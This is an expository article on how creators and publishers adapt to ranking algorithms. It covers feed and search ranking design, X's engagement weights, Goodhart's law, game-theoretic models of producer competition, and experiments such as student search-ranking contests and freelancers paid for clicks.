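# How Creators and Publishers Adapt to Ranking Algorithms, from Clickbait to AI Answers

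## What a ranking system rewards and what producers can change

A ranking system, or ranker, is software that orders or selects content for a user. Rankers fill social media feeds, sort search results and order products in online shops. The people who supply the content ("producers"), such as journalists, video makers, website owners and sellers, depend on the attention that a high ranking brings, and many change their work to get one. Supply-side adaptation is change in what producers make that happens because the ranking rewards it. Its best-known form is search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing pages, links and site structure to rank higher in search results. Clickbait headlines and bought product reviews are other forms. Since AI systems began to read web pages and write a single answer from them, a newer business has developed in getting clients' pages into those answers.

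Telling whether a given change in online content was a response to ranking algorithms is harder than the familiar stories suggest, partly because of how those algorithms work.

### From a pool of items to a ranked list

Platforms publish little about their rankers, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A platform starts with all the items it could show, which may number in the millions. Automated filters remove those that break the rules. Candidate generation, a fast and rough step, then cuts the rest to about 500 items the user might care about, such as recent posts from accounts they follow or items picked by a small version of the main model that takes less computation. The main model scores these items and the software sorts them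 by score. A last pass reorders the top of the list for variety, so that, for example, angry posts about one political story do not fill the screen.

The rewards lie in the score. For each item the platform's models estimate the probability that this particular user will click, comment, share and so on. A formula multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

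Clicks, comments and shares are the ranking signals here, meaning the measurable features or behaviours that the ranker uses. The models are trained on records of past behaviour to make accurate predictions. The weights are set separately, either by staff using their judgement or by a procedure that tunes them toward a company goal such as keeping users from leaving. Most formulas also contain terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for content that looks like an ad farm.

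X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code for its "For You" feed, so its system is the easiest to inspect. As X (2026) describes it, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A single model then estimates the chance that the user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system gives positive weights to positive actions and negative weights to hostile ones. X has removed its hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, so the ranking now depends almost entirely on past engagement.

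JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's ranking code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. People often miss that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. If the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023. The weights also change. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread on a later release, puts the like at 0.708 and traces the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by the time of the thread.

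Search starts from a query, so relevance to the query matters more than a guess about what will hold the user's attention. Google says its search works in three stages: it crawls the web and downloads pages, stores an analysis of each page's content in an index, and matches queries against that index, using information such as the user's location. Google does not accept payment for ranking a page, so outside the advertising slots, a page owner who wants a higher position has to change something the ranking system measures.

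### Why a click is not the value it stands for

Take a feed with room for one more story and two candidates about the same council meeting. Article A's headline gives the outcome: the council will close the library in June. Article B's headline promises that readers won't believe what the council has done. Invented figures for 1,000 readers of each might look like this:

| | Article A | Article B |
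|---|---|---|
| Readers who click | 60 | 100 |
| Of those, glad they read it | 48 | 30 |
| Readers who hide the story | 2 | 15 |
| Score: P(click) | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Score: P(click) − 2 × P(hide) | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Score: P(click) − 4 × P(hide) | 0.052 | 0.040 |

A ranker that scores by clicks puts B first, although A satisfies more readers. Many of the 940 people who scrolled past A learned what they wanted from the headline, but neither the ranker nor the table counts them as satisfied. Subtracting points when readers hide a story helps only if the weight on hides is large enough, and no measurement reveals the correct weight. A weight of 4 puts A first only until B's publisher finds a wording that still draws 100 clicks but provokes 5 hides instead of 15. B then scores 0.080 and ranks first again, with perhaps the same 30 satisfied readers.

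Publishers game a ranking when they raise a signal without raising the value to users that the signal stands for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measured once people gain by moving it. Clicks may track usefulness fairly well among headlines written without a ranker in mind, but the link weakens when writers find other ways to get clicks. In web search, *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) describes the same problem with content match, the overlap between a page's text and the query. Search engines used content match as a stand-in for relevance, which gave page owners a reason to write for the match and made it a worse guide to relevance. Keeping the measure secret does not work for long against many clever adversaries, so the paper argues for simple measures that page owners have little power to move.

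Goodhart's law can apply even when no publisher is gaming the ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a recommender and a single user whose stated preferences drift toward whatever the recommender has been serving, then tries 100,000 settings of the recommender. The best setting for the user's true satisfaction scored 56,539 on both the true goal and the measure. The setting with the highest measured score reached 61,099, which is 8% higher, but its true score was 986, which is 98% lower. The paper presents this result as only suggestive, which seems right for one toy model, but the result does show how abruptly a measure and its goal can diverge.

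Studies of real feeds find less dramatic results in the same direction. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a newest-first feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said those posts made them feel worse about that side. A later study, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared their "For You" feeds with the feeds of accounts they had chosen to follow. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranker counts those replies. A survey may not capture what people value any better than their clicks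 do, but the gap between the two is hard to dismiss.

### What producers can change

Producers can change nearly everything a ranking system's weights apply to, but not the weights themselves. Keywords and links affect whether a page enters the candidate pool and how well it matches a query. Titles and thumbnails influence the decision to click, which most people make before they have seen anything else. A video's length affects its watch time. In product search, sellers can press customers for reviews or buy them.

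Producers can also change how often they post. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) treats this as their main choice, made in response to how the platform allocates traffic. X's ranker lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author in one feed. By JOPR's reading, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* soon advised companies to space out their announcements and have employees engage with them in the first ten minutes.

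Most of these levers can work for or against the user. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a producer who can put effort into quality or into gaming tricks. Both raise engagement, but only quality makes the user better off, and tricks take less effort to produce a given amount of engagement. A video maker who wants more watch time can add substance, or can make the video "moreish", so that people keep watching past the point where they enjoy it. Either approach can produce the same watch time. A single video can also do both, which is one reason it is hard to sort real content into honest and gamed.

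Producers can learn some of what a ranker rewards. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that YouTube creators cannot directly set the numbers that represent their videos in the system, or see the numbers that represent users. But popular creators have detailed statistics on views, audiences and sources of traffic, and they can copy rivals and experiment. On X they can now read the weights themselves or rely on someone else's summary. Social Media Today, for example, passed on a reporter's list of point values as a guide to what to post. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* named gaming as a risk of publishing it. A producer can also make rewarded content without understanding the ranker, if the ranker spreads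 what happens to suit it. How often producers adapt knowingly and how often they are selected in this way is an empirical question.

### Two feedback loops

In the first loop, the model learns from users. The feed predicts what a person will engage with, shows it, and uses their response to choose what to show next, as researchers who ran the X study explained in Fast Company Middle East. In the second loop, producers change the pool of content that the model ranks. A publisher sees which of its stories spread, commissions more like them and drops the rest. Hron and colleagues isolate this second loop by holding the recommender and its users fixed and letting only the producers change what they make. Each producer looks for the content that captures the most attention, given what the others publish.

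Platforms are good at measuring how users respond to a ranking change but poor at measuring how producers respond. Their standard tool is the A/B test, which gives a new ranker to some users and the old one to others and compares the results. Hron and colleagues explain that this misses producers' responses because a platform cannot easily split producers into two separate groups, and because producers often take longer to adapt than the test runs. Both groups of users therefore see content made for the old ranker, and a change can pass its test but do harm a year later. Immorlica and colleagues similarly note that ranking for engagement maximizes engagement when the pool of content is fixed, but may not do so once producers have responded.

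The second loop also explains how a system that only predicts clicks can be part of a process that raises them. Suppose a pool holds 80 plain articles that 6% of readers click and 20 teasing ones that 10% click. A feed that picks at random gets 6.8 clicks per 100 showings. A ranker with perfect predictions shows only the teasing articles and gets 10, the most this pool allows. The publishers of the plain articles then lose their traffic and start to tease, and a few of them stumble on a style that 12% of readers click. The model learns to predict the 12% correctly, the feed fills with that style, and rivals copy it. In every round, the model only makes accurate predictions. Clicks rise because the feed gives traffic to the articles with the highest predictions, and publishers search for styles that will win that traffic. This is optimization pressure, a process that keeps moving content toward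 a higher score on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it.

This is largely why AI safety researchers study feeds. Someone who inspected only the predictor would correctly find a model trained for accuracy, but would misunderstand the system around it. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) treats fitting recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society as a relative of the value alignment problem, the task of making an AI system's behaviour match the values of whoever it acts for. The pure predictor is an idealization, though. Where a platform tunes its weights to increase retention, as Thorburn and colleagues report of Google and LinkedIn, the ranking system itself is designed to raise a metric, in addition to the pressure from the market around it.

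### Three explanations for the same change

Suppose that attacks on political opponents made up 10% of what a platform's users saw one year and 20% a few years later. The ranker may have caused the rise by choosing attacks more often, even if they still made up 10% of all posts. Producers may have caused it by writing more attacks, which raised their share of all posts. Or users may want attacks and have followed angrier accounts, in which case the share would have doubled in a newest-first feed too. The rise alone is consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

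Studies can test the ranker's effect by changing the ranking while keeping the pool of posts the same. The Twitter audit did this, as did a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 US users of X, published in *Nature* and described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching people to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that a ranker can change what people do and think even when producers don't adapt. The experiment doesn't show how producers respond to ranking, because both groups drew on the same supply of posts.

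Showing that producers respond to a ranking system requires evidence on what they make, ideally from before and after a change in what the system rewards, with a comparison group that the change did not affect. Without that group, the effects of a new owner, an election or a cheaper editing tool can be mistaken for a response to the ranking.

Audience demand is the hardest of the three to rule out. Milli and colleagues allow that users might prefer divisive or hostile content even after reflection. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers some evidence against this. In two experiments, people could distinguish their ordinary engagement feed from a version that software had re-ranked by their chosen values, though less reliably as the combination of values grew more complicated. But recognizing the re-ranked feed doesn't mean they would choose to spend time on it.

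The chronological feed, the usual baseline in this research, shows posts in the order people posted them, but those people had spent years posting to a ranked feed and seeing what did well there. If that experience changed what they post, the baseline already includes the change, and comparing the two feeds will understate what ranking has done.

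## Models of producers competing for a place in the ranking

Clickbait can take over a feed even if the ranker never learns anything. Suppose that clickbait makes up 10% of the items in a pool, and that each clickbait item gets 1.5 times as many clicks as a plain one. Nobody retrains the ranker or changes its weights. After each round, producers replace the pool with copies of what they saw, copying each kind of item in proportion to the clicks it received. The odds of clickbait start at 1 to 9, and every round multiplies them by 1.5:

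odds of clickbait after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

Clickbait makes up about 46% of the pool after five rounds (odds of 0.84) and 86.5% after ten (odds of 6.4). This is a case of blind selection, because the producers don't need to know why the copied items did well.

The ranker may have little to do with the spread of clickbait. If the factor of 1.5 comes entirely from readers, who click teasing headlines more often, clickbait would spread just as fast in a newest-first feed. If the frozen ranker also shows each clickbait item twice as often as a plain one, the factor becomes 3, and clickbait reaches 96% after five rounds instead of 46%. That difference is the ranker's contribution. The result also depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With a factor of 1.1, clickbait reaches only 22% after ten rounds, and if readers tire of teasing headlines as they become common, the spread stops earlier.

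The copying rule is crude but has some support. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) cites theory and experiments in which publishers tend to mimic pages that ranked highly in the past. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) gives a reason for copying earlier winners when publishers don't know what the ranker prefers. Copying limits how much worse any of them can do than with the best choice in hindsight.

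Real producers also weigh costs and anticipate rivals, which the copying rule ignores but game theory includes. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their choices and what each earns. Solving it means finding an equilibrium, a state in which no producer gains by changing its content while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is pure if each producer settles on one kind of content, and mixed if each draws at random from several kinds. A mixed equilibrium can also represent producers who each make varied items.

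### Exposure games

Hron and colleagues call their model an exposure game. It describes every user and every item by a list of numbers, as many real recommenders do. To score an item for a user, the ranker multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, so the score is high when the item fits the user's tastes. Producers choose what kind of item to make, but cannot raise its score for everyone at once. The ranker then turns scores into chances of being seen:

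chance that a user sees item i = exp(scoreᵢ / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / τ) over all items

The temperature, τ, controls how widely the ranker spreads its showings among items. When τ is near zero, the highest-scoring item gets nearly all of them, and when τ is high, all items get nearly equal shares. A producer's payoff is its chance of being seen, averaged over all users.

Every such game has at least one mixed equilibrium, but a pure one may not exist even with two producers. When a pure equilibrium does exist, what producers make depends largely on the temperature. If it is high enough, they all make the same item, aimed at the average user. If it is low, they target different groups of users, and each tends to place its item between its own users and the nearest rival's.

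This happens because a producer's gain from moving slightly toward one user's tastes is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the user already sees the producer's item. With ten producers and a high temperature, p is close to 0.1 for every user whatever the producers do, so all users are equally worth pursuing and the average of their tastes is the best target. At a low temperature, p is close to 0 or 1 for most users, so p × (1 − p) is close to 0 for them and only the remaining, contested users are worth pursuing.

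In the exposure game, exploration, the practice of showing some items partly at random to learn how users respond, reduces the reward for serving a niche well, and producers stop making niche items. People often expect exploration to increase variety, because it gives niche items more showings when the pool of items is fixed.

Hron and colleagues propose using such a model to audit a ranker before launch. They trained recommenders on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening data from 13,698 LastFM users, then let 10 or 100 simulated producers adjust their items step by step. At a temperature of 1, the producers bunched together on both datasets. Recommenders that described users in more detail (50 numbers each instead of 3) gave producers more reason to target men, who make up 71% of the MovieLens users. The simulated producers tried only small changes, so the audit finds points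 where no small change would help a producer, though a larger one might.

Exposure may be the wrong payoff for producers who depend on watch time or likes. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards producers according to how well an item suits the users who see it. At equilibrium, each producer concentrates on a single feature of users' tastes. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, more randomness again made content more uniform, and left both producers and users worse off. This agreement suggests that the effect of randomness on content doesn't depend on which payoff is used, but both models use the same formula for exposure and assume that users' tastes never change.

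### When producers specialize

Exposure games leave out the cost of making content. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) includes this cost and lets producers choose an item's genre and quality. The ranker shows each user the item with the highest score for that user. A producer earns one unit per user it wins and pays a cost that grows as quality raised to a power β, where β is at least 1.

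This game has no pure equilibrium. If two producers tie for a user, either can win that user by making its item slightly better. If nobody is tied, a winner can make its item slightly worse, save money and keep its users. Producers therefore choose quality at random. With two producers, one user and β = 1, each picks a quality uniformly between 0 and 1. An item of quality 0.7 beats the rival 70% of the time and costs 0.7, so it breaks even on average, as does every other choice in the range.

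Whether producers specialize depends on what it costs to please different people with one item. Suppose one user wants only drama, another wants only comedy, and an item that gives one unit of value to just one of them costs 1. By the model's usual measure of quality, an item that gives one unit to each of them costs 2 raised to the power β/2, which is 1.41 when β is 1, 2 when β is 2, and 4 when β is 4. One item for both therefore costs less than two separate items when β is below 2, and more when β is above 2.

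The threshold in the full model is also 2 for these two users. For any two equally large groups it is 2 / (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their tastes. At 60 degrees the threshold is 4, and it grows without limit as the groups' tastes become alike. It doesn't depend on the number of producers. Above the threshold, as long as the number of producers is finite, they spread over infinitely many blends of drama and comedy rather than only drama or comedy.

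Specialization has a drawback for users because it weakens competition. When every producer makes the same genre, competition drives profit to zero. In the example with two producers, the drama and comedy fans, and β = 4, each producer keeps an expected profit of 0.5 that competition would otherwise have forced it to spend on quality. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users gain or lose overall. Their estimates from MovieLens data suggest that specialization is more likely when a recommender describes users with more numbers, so a technical setting can influence how varied the content is.

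Generative AI changes these models by making content easier to produce. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), all creators have access to it, and at equilibrium none strictly prefers to work without it. Unless the AI is perfectly trained, its use distorts the mix of content, whatever payments the platform offers under the paper's compensation scheme.

### Clickbait and quality

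In the models so far, winning a user means serving that user well. Immorlica and colleagues drop that assumption with their model of quality and gaming tricks. In their simplest example, with q for the amount of quality and g for the amount of gaming:

engagement = q + g

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

producer's cost = q + γ × g

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item nobody put effort into, and γ, which is always below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those with a benefit of at least zero, because the user would skip anything worse. A producer earns 1 if the platform shows its item and 0 otherwise, minus its costs.

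A producer adds clickbait, which takes less effort than quality, until the user's benefit falls to zero. To add more, the producer must also raise quality to keep the user from leaving. Clickbait and quality therefore rise together, and the highest-quality items contain the most clickbait.

The table shows averages for the item the user sees, calculated from their formulas. The averages are for two producers and identical users, with t and α both set to 1 and tricks free to use (γ = 0).

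| What the ranker rewards | Quality | Gaming | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but the tricks cancel all of its value. Random choice gives producers no reason to invest in quality or tricks, so they make effortless content. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random choice whenever users are alike and effortless content has some positive value to them. If effortless content has no value, both methods leave users with nothing. When two groups of users differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can be better. In the watch-time version of the model, engagement ranking is better in some cases where the groups are fairly similar. The result is therefore a warning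 about what can happen, and it depends heavily on the value of effortless content.

Making tricks more expensive can lower quality, since producers spend more of their budget on them. In the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the average quality that users see from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula could improve quality by making it cheaper to game, whereas the usual worry is that publication lowers quality. But cheaper gaming doesn't increase the user's benefit in this example. The benefit rises slightly with the cost of tricks, from 0 to 0.08, because some producers now stop short of the user's limit.

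When users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Each producer aims at one small group, and the reward for winning that group is too small to justify investing much in quality. When users are identical, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that gaming and quality go together, on Twitter survey data from Milli and colleagues' audit. The survey asked 1,730 people about the top ten tweets in their engagement feed and in their chronological feed. Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by the tweet author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.131 in the engagement feed and 0.086 in the chronological feed. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was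 0.004, indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak support because likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets get more likes, not that they are higher quality. Many other emotions in the data, including positive ones, also correlated with more likes, so perhaps people like expressive tweets.

### Rankings that never settle

Search engines have traditionally aimed to put the most relevant page first, a rule known as the probability ranking principle. This rule serves users best when the set of pages is fixed. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rule can leave competing publishers with no stable outcome.

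Their example has two publishers who would both prefer to write the same page. That page is at 0 on a scale, and the page that exactly answers the query is at 1. The publisher whose page is closer to 1 ranks first and receives a payoff of 1, while a tie gives each publisher 0.5. Each publisher also loses λ times the square of its page's distance from 0, with λ set to 0.8.

Both publishers start at 0 and earn 0.5. One moves to 0.1, takes first place and earns 0.992. The other then moves to 0.2, takes first place and earns 0.968. They keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1, where it earns only 0.2. The rival could tie by moving to 1 as well, but it would earn 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it returns to 0. The leader then drops back to 0.1 and still wins, the rival overtakes it at 0.2, and the cycle repeats. If λ, the weight on the penalty for changes, were 0.5 or less, both could stay at 1 and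 neither would gain by leaving.

Other assumptions give the opposite result. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that under the same ranking principle, authors who change their content one at a time, each to their own advantage, always reach a pure equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues describe that line of work as having authors choose from a finite list of topics, whereas in their own model a page can move by any amount. Both results are valid, so a claim that relevance ranking is stable or unstable has to specify which kind of change publishers can make.

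Competing for several queries adds another source of instability. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2025), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, point out that this is a Colonel Blotto game, an old puzzle in which commanders divide their troops among battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Suppose each page has one unit of attention to divide among three queries. Every division then loses to some other division. A page that splits its attention evenly loses two queries to a page that puts half on each of the first two. That page loses two queries to one that puts 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the third, which loses two to a page with half on each of the last two.

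Researchers have proposed several remedies. Madmon and colleagues make a publisher's exposure rise linearly with how much closer its page is to the query than its competitors' pages are on average. They prove that publishers who keep improving their position then always settle. Under a softmax rule, like the one in exposure games, publishers can still cycle in theory, but they settled in almost all of the team's simulations, where the rule also served users better than putting the most relevant page first. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz keep the ordinary ranking and add fixed documents to the collection, at most one per publisher. These act like a reserve price at an auction, so a publisher can no longer win an extra query by devoting only a small part of its page to it.

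Making results more varied does not guarantee stability. Reinman and colleagues analyse two standard methods for covering different aspects of a query and find that either can leave publishers without an equilibrium. They design alternatives that avoid this problem. They also note that researchers have begun to model search engines that summarize pages with AI.

### When the platform learns over time

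Platforms also learn which producers to recommend. In the 2026 version of *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues model a platform that has to recommend a producer before it has any information about that producer's newest item, so it relies on the producer's record. Producers earn 1 each time the platform recommends them, pay for quality in every round, and value future earnings less than present ones.

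With two standard learning algorithms, producers' effort shrinks toward zero. The algorithms change their recommendations only a little after each piece of feedback, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If a producer adds an amount of quality p today, its chance of a recommendation in each later round rises by at most about η × p. If each round's earnings are worth 0.9 of the previous round's, all the later rounds together are worth 9 times one round, so the added quality brings in at most 9 × η × p. If it costs p², the producer will not choose p above 9 × η. That limit is 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.009 at a rate of 0.001. Standard schedules lower the rate over time, which is sensible when the content on offer doesn't respond to the algorithm, but here it removes the reward for effort.

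Raising the learning rate alone creates other problems, including doubt about whether an equilibrium exists. Hu and colleagues propose permanently removing any producer whose quality falls below a set level. That level has to be just below the point where producers would rather quit. With ten equal producers, each wins a tenth of the recommendations, and a removal takes effect one round late, so staying in is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per round. If quality p costs p², the highest level producers will accept is just under 0.3. Producers then keep their effort steady until the final round, when removal no longer matters and their effort drops to zero. A more elaborate version sets a different standard for each producer, so that they serve different users instead of all competing for the same ones. Both versions assume that the platform sees the quality of every item after each round, including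 items it did not recommend.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) models a platform that designs its ranking to sell as much advertising as it can. The platform filters out low-ability creators, shows middling ones only to viewers interested in their topic, and also shows the best ones to viewers with no interest in it. The extra attention rewards the top creators for working harder, and their better content lets the platform show more ads to the interested viewers. If ads are lucrative enough, paying creators in money removes the irrelevant recommendations. In this model, viewers can get a worse feed even if no creator games the ranking.

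### Assumptions behind the results

A single counterexample from a model of this kind can refute a general claim, such as that more exploration always means more variety. These models can also show which conditions a result depends on, such as the cost of changing a page. They cannot be used to measure how large an effect is on a real platform, and small changes in the setup can reverse the result. Hron and colleagues show that the same audience can produce zero, one, several or infinitely many near-stable outcomes, depending only on the temperature, and they caution against treating their model's predictions as definitive.

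Most of the results depend on producers choosing their content rationally. Hron and colleagues defend this assumption for YouTube, arguing that a few popular, high-earning creators draw most of the traffic and have money at stake. The frozen-ranker example shows that clickbait can spread without any calculation, so the general trend doesn't depend on rational producers, but the more specific predictions do. In the clickbait model, for example, tricks and quality rise together only because producers know exactly how much clickbait a user will tolerate.

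Producers in these models usually know the rules too. In exposure games they also control exactly how the ranker represents their items, which Hron and colleagues consider their least realistic assumption. When the rules are hidden, imitation makes sense, but imitators may never find the content that a fully informed producer would make. Laboratory contests among writers can test this, because the experimenter controls how much the writers know.

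The most important simplification in these models may be their treatment of quality. Each model reduces it to one number, or to a fit between an item and a fixed set of tastes, so a careful article and an entertaining one differ only in score. The clickbait model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it affects their central result. Real clickbait often works because readers discover the trick only after clicking. If readers cannot judge an item in advance, producers no longer need to add quality to keep them from skipping it, and the link between quality and tricks disappears. Whether the link returns depends on how well readers remember which producers misled them and whether the ranker uses that memory.

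## Experiments that reward writers for rank or attention

Most of the game-theoretic models assume that producers know the ranking criteria. To see what people do when they don't, researchers have run contests in which students edit short texts to climb a search ranking. Others have paid writers for readers' clicks, or trained language models on audience approval.

### Students competing for the top search result

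Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, describe a contest among 52 students in a search engine course. Each student wrote for three of 31 search queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", against four or five rivals per query. Entries were plain text of up to 150 words. The contest ran for eight rounds. From the second round on, students saw the previous ranking and their rivals' texts before editing their own. High ranks earned bonus points for the exam.

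The students never saw the ranking formula. It combined 25 measurements of each text, such as how many of the query's words it contained, with a reward for differing from a sample text that everyone received at the start. Students could copy parts of a rival's entry, but a full copy was ranked last. If at least four of five human judges called an entry keyword-stuffed (crammed with search words), it had a 50% chance of dropping one place.

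Raifer and colleagues followed the texts that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. On the measurements they plotted, these texts moved toward the earlier winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. The students were in effect adapting to a formula they could not see. But this analysis covers only texts that eventually won, so it is better evidence of what worked than of what the typical loser did.

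A prediction test supports the same conclusion. Raifer and colleagues trained software to pick the next winner from the previous round's losers, using 15 measures of how each text had changed and how close it had come to the last winner. Without access to the formula, the software correctly labelled 87.8% of the texts as winners or losers. Calling every text a loser would have scored 75.3%. Besides copying the last winner, adding the query's words improved a text's chances, whether or not that winner had used them.

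The share of texts that judges found relevant to the query also generally fell over the eight rounds, which Raifer and colleagues take as a sign of the harm that search engine optimization does. Their own rules weaken this reading, because they had told students that texts need not be relevant, and from the second round the formula rewarded moving away from a relevant sample. Some students did so by adding noise and off-topic material. The fall in relevance is therefore good evidence that writers will write badly when rewarded for it, but not that search rankings in general have this effect.

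Keyword stuffing declined until the fifth round and then rose. In that round, Raifer and colleagues raised the prize for first place from two thirds of a point to a full point and stopped giving points to anyone below third. Higher stakes may well have brought the stuffing back, but no group kept the old prizes for comparison, so the timing is the only evidence. *Competitive Retrieval* describes later contests in which students wrote one text for several queries at once and again copied earlier winners.

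### Steering writers through the ranking

If writers copy whatever ranks first, a search engine can change what they write by changing what ranks first. *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with 100 students in 240 contests of five rounds each. Only two students competed in each contest, though they didn't know it, and most of the other entries came from the 2017 contest.

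In 150 of the contests, the experimenters put a text of their own at the top of every ranking, whatever score the formula gave it. For the query "barbados", where the searcher wants the island's history, the students began with a relevant sample text. The planted texts had the following effects across all queries:

| Text planted in first place | Barbados example | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
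| Covers one narrow sub-topic | The flag | Moved toward the sub-topic; relevance to the main topic fell until round three, then partly recovered |
| Uses the query's words but is irrelevant | Two pirates | Wrote far fewer relevant texts |
| Relevant but very short (30 words on average) | The island's size | Shortened their texts until round four, then lengthened them slightly |
| Relevant but avoids the query's words | Calls the island "Bimshire" | Cut the query's words, then put some back in the last round or two |

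The last row is the most surprising. These students were taking a course on search engines and knew that rankers favor texts that contain the query's words, as the ranker in this contest did. They removed the words anyway because the top text lacked them, and some probably lost places as a result. Economists call it herding when people set aside what they know to follow what others appear to have found out.

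The late reversals suggest that writers eventually stop following a false signal. Goren and colleagues think students noticed that imitating the planted text was not moving them up. A real bias in the formula would be harder to recognize, because writers who followed it would gain places.

The researchers also ran 60 contests in which the ranking formula favoured texts resembling a handful of documents on one sub-topic. Students' vocabulary moved toward the sub-topic even more than it did with a planted text, while relevance to the main query was almost the same at the end as at the start. Human judges, however, saw a significantly larger gain in relevance for the target sub-topic than for a comparison sub-topic only when the students had a planted text to copy.

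Search engines also steer writers openly by publishing advice, but these students had only the rankings to guide them. Goren and colleagues don't expect a search engine to steer writers through rankings deliberately. They worry about accidental biases in a formula, such as one older scoring method's known tendency to favour short documents, and about a publisher who gets one slanted text to the top and lets everyone else copy it.

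### Freelancers paid for clicks

The student contests had judges but no readers, so they could not show how chasing attention affects what an audience learns. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 writers through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to summarize scientific findings for the public. They wrote 595 summaries, each with a headline and about three sentences, of eight research articles on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. They worked from each article's abstract and a press release, and earned about $19 on average.

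The three groups of writers had different instructions and different ways to earn a $5 bonus. Writers in one group earned it if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, those in another if a reader chose to read more, and those in the third if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared. Coders who didn't know which bonus a writer had been offered split each summary into statements and checked them against the source materials.

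Writers paid for accuracy made an average of 4.3 accurate statements per summary, 0.35 inaccurate ones, and 0.84 that the materials neither supported nor contradicted. Writers paid for clicks made 0.61 fewer accurate statements and 0.62 more unsupported ones. Writers paid for shares made 0.82 fewer accurate statements and 0.87 more unsupported ones. The number of inaccurate statements barely changed in either group.

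Much of the new material was meant to make the research matter to the reader, with phrases like "you will learn how to sleep better". It replaced details of method. Who or what the researchers had studied was mentioned in 48% of the accuracy-paid summaries, 39% of the click-paid summaries and 34% of the share-paid summaries. The share of summaries containing exclamation marks rose from 5% to about 28%.

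So the writers did not lie more about what scientists had found, but a summary can report a study correctly and still tell readers to change their diet based only on a correlation. Serra-Garcia coded such unjustified implications separately and found them in 29% of summaries by writers paid for accuracy. The figure was 12 percentage points higher when the bonus depended on shares, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

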